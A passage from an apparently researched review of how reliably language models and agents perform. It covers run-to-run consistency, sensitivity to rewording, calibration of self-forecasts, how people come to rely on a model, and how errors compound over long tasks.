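Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of more capable AI systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) replied on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the experiments do not support conclusions about future systems and that the paper mixes its technical definition of "incoherence" with the word's ordinary meaning. RobertM points out that, under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as coherent.

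Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, answered that we would be in a much better position with the model that has tiny errors. He also expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. The paper's conference abstract uses "incoherence", while the current text uses "error-incoherence", which makes the narrower meaning clearer.

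RobertM's example also matters for a user who only wants to predict errors. Suppose a new model reduces squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Variance's share of the error rises from 33% to 71%, even though variance halves and total error falls by more than three quarters. The user can use this share to judge whether repeated runs would expose the remaining errors, but not to estimate how many there are.

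Two other critiques concern the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the main result does not establish the paper's conclusion, because the result groups questions by the number of reasoning tokens the models used. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that a single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

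Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism behind the trend. They also needed tasks with a clear right answer, because bias is defined relative to a target. They expect bias to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train it towards the wrong objective. Their results therefore don't rule out systematic errors on tasks where training rewarded the wrong thing.

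### Agents that repeat the same task

Rabanser and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in agents, which use tools and take a series of actions. Their paper, published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, corrects a mistake that readers found in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

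The agents attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, leaving 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults.

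Outcome consistency is

C = (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If all five runs succeed, p = 1 and C = (2 − 1)² = 1. If three of the five succeed, p = 0.6 and C = (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The imaginary airline agent that approves a refund in three attempts out of five therefore scores almost as badly as possible. One failure in five runs is enough to bring C down to 0.36. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so C is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

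Scores estimated from five runs are somewhat too high on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can never split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all have the same result, so its measured score would average 0.2.

Outcome consistency is closely related to pass^k (all k runs succeed) and pass@k (at least one does). For two runs, expanding the square in the formula gives

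pass^2 = accuracy − (1 − C)/4

pass@2 = accuracy + (1 − C)/4,

if C comes from the true success probabilities. An agent with 80% accuracy and a consistency of 0.6 would succeed at least once in 90% of pairs of runs but both times in only 70%. Rabanser and colleagues note that the inconsistency they measured appears directly as a gap between pass@k and pass^k.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Token use and computation also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

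Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Another possible reason is that a weak model can score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent.

### Consistency and difficulty

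GAIA's tasks have three levels of difficulty. Consistency typically either rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, depending on the model. It was usually not lowest at the middle level, where one might expect the most variation because easy tasks should nearly always succeed and very hard ones nearly always fail.

Under this formula, consistency can fall or rise as tasks get harder. It falls from 0.64 to 0.04 if harder tasks lower a model's chance of success from 90% to 60%, but rises from 0.04 to 0.64 if they lower another model's chance from 40% to 10%. Rabanser and colleagues likewise attribute the gains in consistency on harder tasks to models that failed more uniformly. Difficulty can therefore predict run-to-run variation only relative to a particular model's ability. Variation should be greatest on tasks that the model completes about half the time.

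After each task, the researchers also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models, though nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates failures from successes, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, it was no better than chance for most models. Both measures were slightly worse on harder tasks.

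Errors in the benchmark caused some of the apparent overconfidence. An agent that completes a task correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty airline tasks improved calibration markedly but did not reliably improve consistency. With a wrong answer key, an agent's correct work can be marked as a failure on every run.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

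A model that succeeds at everything is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only in this limit of perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. Below the limit, two models with the same score can differ as much as the patchy and the erratic model. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

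The reply is convincing when accuracy is moderate but less so when it is high. Accuracy sets a minimum for consistency, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs can have a consistency anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 90% accuracy the minimum is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. A more capable agent therefore does eventually become consistent on a fixed set of tasks. That doesn't help if users respond to each improvement by assigning harder work, where the agent again succeeds only part of the time.

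The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and from a single set of supporting software for each. Newer models, or the same models in better software, could behave differently. Results at temperature zero may also overstate the consistency users get, since an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

### Small changes to the request

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task and divided the accuracy on these by the accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. If accuracy fell from 60% to 54%, the score would be 0.9. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead to a completely different search. Most models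 handled tool failures and changed data formats well, which makes their sensitivity to wording more surprising. The score may understate that sensitivity, because tasks that start failing after a rewording can cancel out tasks that start succeeding.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested smaller tasks with stricter scoring. They started from 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and generated nine variants of each. Three reworded the prompt, three added a compatible instruction, and three changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model passed a test case only if it satisfied the original prompt and all nine variants.

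| Requirements tested | Model | Accuracy | All ten prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Number of words | GPT-5 | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Number of words | Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 40.0% |

Rewording accounts for only part of these drops. GPT-5 passed the original and its three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the original and the three prompts with an extra instruction. Passing ten prompts is also harder than passing one, even if the changes make no difference. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases. It actually passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures were concentrated in certain test cases. For Qwen3-32B on word counts, the same calculation gives 16%, compared with an actual 40%.

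A fairer test of wording would compare ten variants of a prompt with ten runs of the original. Dong and colleagues set the open models to always output the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should nearly always have given the same result, and changes in the prompts probably explain most of the variation. Users can't set GPT-5's temperature, so some of its failures could have occurred without any change in the prompt.

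The familiarity of the wording did not predict the failures. Dong and colleagues used the probability that two smaller Qwen models assigned to each prompt's text to forecast success. The AUROC was 0.50 for one model and 0.53 for the other, which is close to chance.

Sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping one that met the requirements worked much better. With three samples per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B model overtook Llama-3.3-70B, which had been the best open model with one. This method requires a program that can check whether a response meets the requirements, which is available for word counts but not for most requests.

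On short mathematics problems, rewording matters less. Golsefid expanded 100 school problems into 4,473 tests for four models, the strongest being o4-mini from 2025. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and changes of format well. All four did badly when the prompt included instructions that contradicted the task, and on problems with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

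## Whether models and users can tell in advance

Users may be able to predict whether a model's answer is right, or whether it will do a task correctly, from the model's own warnings or from their sense of what it can do. Researchers have tested both against actual results.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. In the example of the invented poet Dante Alberti, the model gave Florence a probability of 40%, low enough to suggest that the answer might be wrong. With longer answers, the probability also depends on the wording. If a model has an 80% chance of naming Florence but spreads it evenly over four phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only 20%. If the model reasons before answering, the probability can be misleadingly high. Once it has concluded that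 the poet was born in Florence, it will repeat this in its final answer with a probability close to 100%, even if the reasoning was wrong.

A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and can cover a whole task instead of one answer. But the model generates this percentage as text, and it may not match the token probabilities. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested older models on causal judgment and logical fallacies. It found that the stated percentages were usually too high and that token probabilities only partly explained them.

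A third method is to run the model several times at a temperature above zero and measure how often the answers agree. In ten runs, the model would name Florence about four times and give various other answers in the rest, so the user would know to check. This method exposes errors that change from run to run but not an error the model repeats every time.

The fourth method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as input. Researchers record these numbers on questions whose outcomes they know, then train the probe to distinguish successes from failures. A probe can predict an error before the model has written anything, and it may detect a warning sign that is missing from the model's stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) is about such cases. However, a probe requires access to the network's internals, which users of most commercial models don't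 have. It can also learn features of its training questions that don't predict errors on other questions.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging results for self-assessment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates improved when a model first considered many of its own sampled answers, which combines self-assessment with agreement. The team also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. These probabilities rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source text or a hint. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there, which is a serious weakness because users most need forecasts for tasks on which they have no past results.

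### Forecasts before a task begins

Later studies tested how well models could forecast their success on practical work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except in the Claude family, where both this ability and calibration tended to improve.

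In a second experiment, wrong forecasts cost money. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model succeeded and cost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose contracts so that the model could complete half of them, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. Models saw the outcomes of the contracts they had accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose.

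Claude Sonnet 3.5 profited by turning down the contracts it was less sure about, although it had not become better at telling which ones it could complete. If a model accepts half the contracts and completes 60% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = $0.10 per contract offered, so even a model with weak discrimination can profit if it is selective enough. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts. However, the forecasts were too high, even after repeated failures, which made the decisions worse than they could have been.

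Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested forecasts on 100 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines in four files on average. Before the work began, a separate copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. Other copies reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), either with a standard prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average forecast, with AUROC in brackets.

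| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Standard review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All the average forecasts were much too high. A user with enough past results can correct for this by lowering every forecast, and doing so almost eliminated the calibration error in GPT-5.2-Codex's standard reviews. The low AUROC values are harder to fix, because this correction leaves the forecasts in the same order and so doesn't help a user decide which patches to check.

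For all three models, standard reviews were slightly worse at separating good patches from bad ones than forecasts made before the patches were written, although with only 100 tasks none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, the forecast before the work gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. The reviewer found the patch convincing and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

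Looking for bugs first made the forecasts less overconfident but cost about twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches, so it did not help tell them apart. For the other two models, confidence fell more for bad patches, but the sample is again too small to be sure. Asking several models did not help. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

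Confidence during the work was no more informative. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when the work was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done, and it fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked. They asked the working model itself for estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy look for problems such as signs of confusion. The trend may therefore depend on how researchers ask as well as on how the work is going.

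Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests included models from 2026, found that recent agents were better calibrated but not consistently better at discrimination.

### How good a forecast could be

Some of the low AUROC values may be unavoidable. Before a run starts, nothing distinguishes it from other runs of the same task, so the best possible forecast is the task's success rate over many runs. Suppose half of the tasks succeed in 70% of runs and the other half in 30%. A forecaster that knew these rates exactly would rank the successful run higher in 49% of success–failure pairs and give both runs the same forecast in another 42%, for an AUROC of 0.70. If the rates were 90% and 10%, its AUROC would be 0.90.

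Kaddour and colleagues compared each forecast with a single run, so their results don't show how far the models were from this limit. An AUROC of 0.62 could be close to the best possible value if a model completes many of the tasks about half the time, but it is poor if most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recorded the confidence of small Qwen2.5 agents at each step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and measured how well it predicted whether a run would succeed. Across different tasks, confidence had an AUROC of 0.74–0.88 over all steps. Between runs of the same task, its AUROC was about 0.65 over all steps and 0.40–0.53 at the first step, which is no better than chance. The number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome of these runs better, with an AUROC of 0.68–0.75. A high AUROC on a mixed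 set of tasks can therefore mean that confidence tracks task difficulty, even if it doesn't predict which runs of a given task will fail.

### Difficulty ratings on an economics exam

A model can also rate a task's difficulty without solving it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, compared such ratings with results on 60 unpublished graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a clean version and a version with an irrelevant passage added, typically 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without. In separate calls, they were told to rate each version's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

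The table groups the results by each model's own rating of the clean problem. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model failed all ten attempts at the clean problem.

| Difficulty rating | Correct, clean version | Correct, with irrelevant passage | Clean version never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
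| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings were not much use for the rest. Accuracy was nearly the same in the two groups rated easiest and only slightly lower in the third. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185, so the ratings explained about 3% of the variation in accuracy. If a user withheld the problems in the group rated hardest, about a sixth of the total, accuracy would rise only from 60% to about 65%.

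The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall, and in the second group it cut accuracy from 0.677 to 0.534. The models' ratings did not predict this drop. On average, the models rated the versions with the passage as 0.18 points easier, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Models that reason by default were more accurate than the others, but the passage lowered their accuracy by a similar amount.

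Akimitsu also reports that the passage lowered success rates most on problems the models had rated as easy. This is partly because a model that never solves the clean version can't do worse with the passage. When Akimitsu excluded cases in which a model solved the clean version less than half the time, the link between the rating and the drop in success was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the ratings don't reflect the passage's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect is greatest on "easy" problems.

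Checking whether repeated answers agree would not have revealed the damage either. The models' answers were about as stable across the five runs with the passage as without it. In models that cannot reason before answering, the passage made answers slightly more stable but less accurate. But all runs were at temperature zero, and a higher temperature might have exposed more disagreement.

### What people infer from one answer

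Most users judge what a model can do by trying it on a few questions, not by collecting confidence scores. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) explains how this can lead to worse results from a better model. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no calculus, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems. The second model is more capable, but it gets a third of its user's problems wrong, whereas the first model makes no errors on the problems it is given.

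To measure such inferences, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people usually left their estimate unchanged. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to choose pairs more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

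A classifier given both questions predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether people would revise, compared with 0.60 for one given only whether the first answer was right. It predicted that people were more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Some reasonable inferences were wrong. For example, Llama-2-70B correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer puzzle but failed on another puzzle with almost the same wording.

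Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs predicted by their classifier with the actual answers of eight models. For each question they computed

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's belief that the model would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged the scores and scaled them to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights (α = 1), GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392.

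The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences, but people were almost as confident about questions that the weaker model, Alpaca, got wrong. At α = 99 nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. For Alpaca, which made more errors, the figure was about 61%. The comparison does show that GPT-4's greater ability had not made its errors easier for people to predict.

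### Confident wording

The wording of an answer can also influence how much people trust it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game in which they saw only the beginning of each answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on answers that began by expressing certainty, and about 90% chose to look up answers that began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". Almost as many relied on plain statements as on openly confident ones.

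Models seldom hedge unless someone asks them to. In nine models from 2023, only about 5% of answers to ordinary multiple-choice prompts contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompts encouraged such expressions, confident answers were right more often than hedged ones (53% compared with 32%), but nearly half of the confident answers were still wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues trace the overconfidence partly to post-training, because the people who rate answers tend to give lower ratings to expressions of uncertainty. This adds to the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmark grading.

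In another version of the game, players saw each answer and learned whether they had been right to rely on it. Five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions lowered their scores, and the scores stayed lower in later rounds, when the wording was a reliable guide again.

### Reliance after easy and hard failures

If people expect tasks that are hard for them to be hard for a model too, its failures on easy tasks should damage their trust more than its failures on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

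Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price. Only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what an attempt is worth to them. For someone who cares only about average earnings, a 70% chance of success is worth $0.35.

| Error rate in the demonstration | Average bid | Value if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
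|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less when error rates were higher, as the researchers expected. But bids fell by only 6 cents between the lowest and highest error rates, while the value of an attempt fell by 20 cents, assuming the demonstration was a fair guide. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, so they may have based their bids partly on their own skill and the effort involved.

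The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference to bids. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.16). The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller one. In a questionnaire, however, people's expectations of AI dropped more after failures on simple diagrams. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

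Anthis and colleagues suggest that how much people rely on a tool depends on how clearly they can see the pattern in its errors, whether or not that pattern matches what humans find difficult. People rely on calculators, which are nothing like people, because they know what calculators can do. In the experiment, participants found a pattern of failing on simple diagrams about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones. The researchers expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label, but they have not yet tested this.

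The average bid also doesn't show whether participants used the pattern to predict errors and so relied on the tool for the right tasks. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. The experiment therefore measures only how much people rely on a tool overall.

### Known points and the gaps between them

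Gans uses a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres to illustrate a mathematical model of why users have trouble predicting errors. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer to each is a number. These answers follow Brownian motion, a random path in which the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks. The AI system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line from each known point to the next.

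Consider a task at distance x from one end of a gap of length L. An estimate based only on the nearer known point, if that is the one at distance x, would have a variance of x, and one based only on the other point would have a variance of L − x. The best combination of the two satisfies 1/error = 1/x + 1/(L − x), which gives

error = x(L − x)/L.

This expected squared error is zero at the known points and reaches L/4 in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is L/6.

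On the bridge, the error averages 0.33 in the short gaps and 1.33 in the long ones. Since 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, the overall average is 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 1.33 = 1.13. But this figure describes few of the tasks a user might have. The error never exceeds 0.5 in a short gap and ranges from 0 to 2 in a long one. If the known points are scattered at random, the standard deviation of the error across tasks is 89% of its average, so the error on a particular task can easily be far from the average.

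Gans sets the user's gain from relying on the system at 1 − error/q, where q is the largest error the user can tolerate, and the gain from not using it at 0. With q = 1, a user who can't see the gaps loses an average of 0.13 per task by relying on the system, and would do better not to use it. A user of the same system who could see the error in advance would use it for 43% of tasks, which are all those in the short gaps and those near the ends of the long ones. This user would gain an average of about 0.24 per task, counting tasks done without the system as 0.

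Real confidence scores fall somewhere between showing the user the exact error and showing nothing. Gans describes a user who sees the error plus random noise. The more noise there is, the closer this user is to seeing nothing. An agent's forecast with an AUROC near 0.6 is a similarly noisy signal.

In the model, if known points are scattered at random with λ per unit of distance, the average error is 1/(3λ). Improving the system by adding points always helps a user who can see the gaps. A user who can't see them gains nothing until the average error falls below q, because until then they are better off not using the system.

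The model's exact formula assumes that answers follow Brownian motion, that tasks lie on a line and that the system makes the best possible estimate between known points. A smoother path would give smaller errors near the known points. Extra points leave the relative unevenness unchanged only if the lengths of the gaps keep the same relative spread, which they would not if a developer deliberately filled the longest ones. The more general conclusion, that the average is a poor guide to a particular task, requires only that errors vary widely and that users can't see where they are large.

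The idea of distance is harder to apply to real language models. In Gans's model, a task next to a known point always has a small error. Yet GPT-4 decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 and failed on the same sentence with a shift of 12, tasks that most people would consider neighbours. Gans's model can fit such cases only if distance means how similar the tasks are for the AI system, which users can't observe and researchers would have to measure.

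Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, so most fall in long gaps. But people probably ask more often about well-known subjects, which also appear more often in training text. Their questions would be concentrated where the known points are dense. An average that assumes an even spread would therefore overstate their risk, though it would understate the risk for the genealogist who asks about obscure birthdays.

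## How errors combine over many steps

A model takes many steps to book a trip or repair a program, and one wrong step can spoil the result. How often the whole task succeeds depends on the error rate per step, how the errors are spread across tasks, and whether anything corrects them.

### A constant chance of error

The simplest model assumes that every step has the same step accuracy p, which is the probability of getting that step right. It also assumes that steps are independent and that a single error ruins the task. Then

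probability of completing n steps = p^n.

At p = 0.99, a model completes 0.99^100, or 37%, of 100-step tasks. At p = 0.999 it completes 90%. To find the length H that it completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | 100-step tasks completed | Length completed half the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
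| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the length completed half the time by about ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small on such a test. At lower accuracy, a small improvement adds much less length. Going from 80% to 81% adds only a fifth of a step.

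Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce each token from the text so far, including their own earlier output. If every token carries a fixed chance of an error that nothing can undo, the formula implies that the chance of a correct output shrinks towards zero as the output gets longer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in his slides for a 2023 debate, including one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

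### One average, different success rates

Suppose a model gets every step right in half of all tasks and 98% of steps right in the other half, so its average step accuracy is 99%. If every task has 100 steps, it completes all the tasks in the first half and 0.98^100, or 13%, of those in the second. That makes 57% overall, compared with 37% if its step accuracy were 99% on every task. If users can recognize the first half and delegate only those tasks, every task they delegate succeeds.

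The difference grows as tasks get longer. At 500 steps, the uneven model still completes 50% of tasks, while a model with 99% accuracy on every step completes less than 1%.

The uneven model would also seem to improve as it works, even though it does not get better at any task. On the first step, 1% of tasks fail. After 100 steps, most of the bad tasks have already failed and 88% of the tasks still going are from the good half, so only 0.23% fail on the next step. Statisticians call this chance of failing on the next step, given no failure so far, the hazard rate.

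Unevenness within a task can have the opposite effect. If every 100-step task contains one step the model always gets wrong, and the model gets every other step right, its average step accuracy is 99% but it completes no tasks. If it instead gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and makes no errors in the rest, its average is still 99% but it completes 99% of tasks. Average step accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many long tasks will succeed.

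The number of steps also needs a definition, because an agent that keeps failing at a short task can retry it 50 times and leave a long record. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, therefore measure a task's length by the fewest actions the best possible agent would need. They lengthened tasks in four domains, including web browsing and databases, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models. The length at which agents broke down differed between domains, and failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks got longer. The p^n model treats a long task as more steps of the same kind, but a long task may also require an agent to remember a condition from the start, which a short task hardly tests.

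### Errors planted in the history

To measure how step accuracy changes over the course of a task, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model had added the right amount to its own previous total, so one error did not make later turns count as wrong.

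The first experiments tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If its step accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5%.

Part of the explanation may be that the first turn is easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. In separate tests, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total.

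Sinha and colleagues then tested whether errors lead to more errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the text or something else that changes with it. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in these models. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations of text treats its earlier errors as part of the pattern.

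Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the experiment shows that errors in the history cause further errors. This effect does not explain why so few runs reached turn 15 without an error, because the history contains no errors until the first one occurs. Self-conditioning therefore does not change the success rate in tasks where a single error means failure. It matters when further errors add to the damage or when the model can still repair the first.

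The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models had their reasoning mode on. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim more for the right answer than for a plausible continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

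Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. The table gives the largest number of additions each model from 2025 completed correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps. Under the p^n model, GPT-5's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.99%, or one error in nearly 10,000 additions.

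The running total is an extreme case, because one wrong addition makes every later total wrong unless another error cancels it. Real tasks give a model more chances to recover, but they can also go wrong in more ways. Sinha and colleagues examined other researchers' records of failed agent runs and estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These figures depend on judgments about which steps were wrong.

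### False claims within one answer

A long answer can go wrong in a similar way without any tools or turns. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long factual answers, with reasoning turned off. A Claude model split the answers into claims and searched the web for support. Chakrabarti then compared how often an unsupported claim followed a supported claim and how often it followed another unsupported one:

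relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this one unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this one supported).

A value of 1 would mean that whether one claim is supported does not help predict whether the next one is. Topic difficulty can also move the value away from 1, because most claims on harder topics will be unsupported. To reduce this problem, the table includes only answers with at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

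| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

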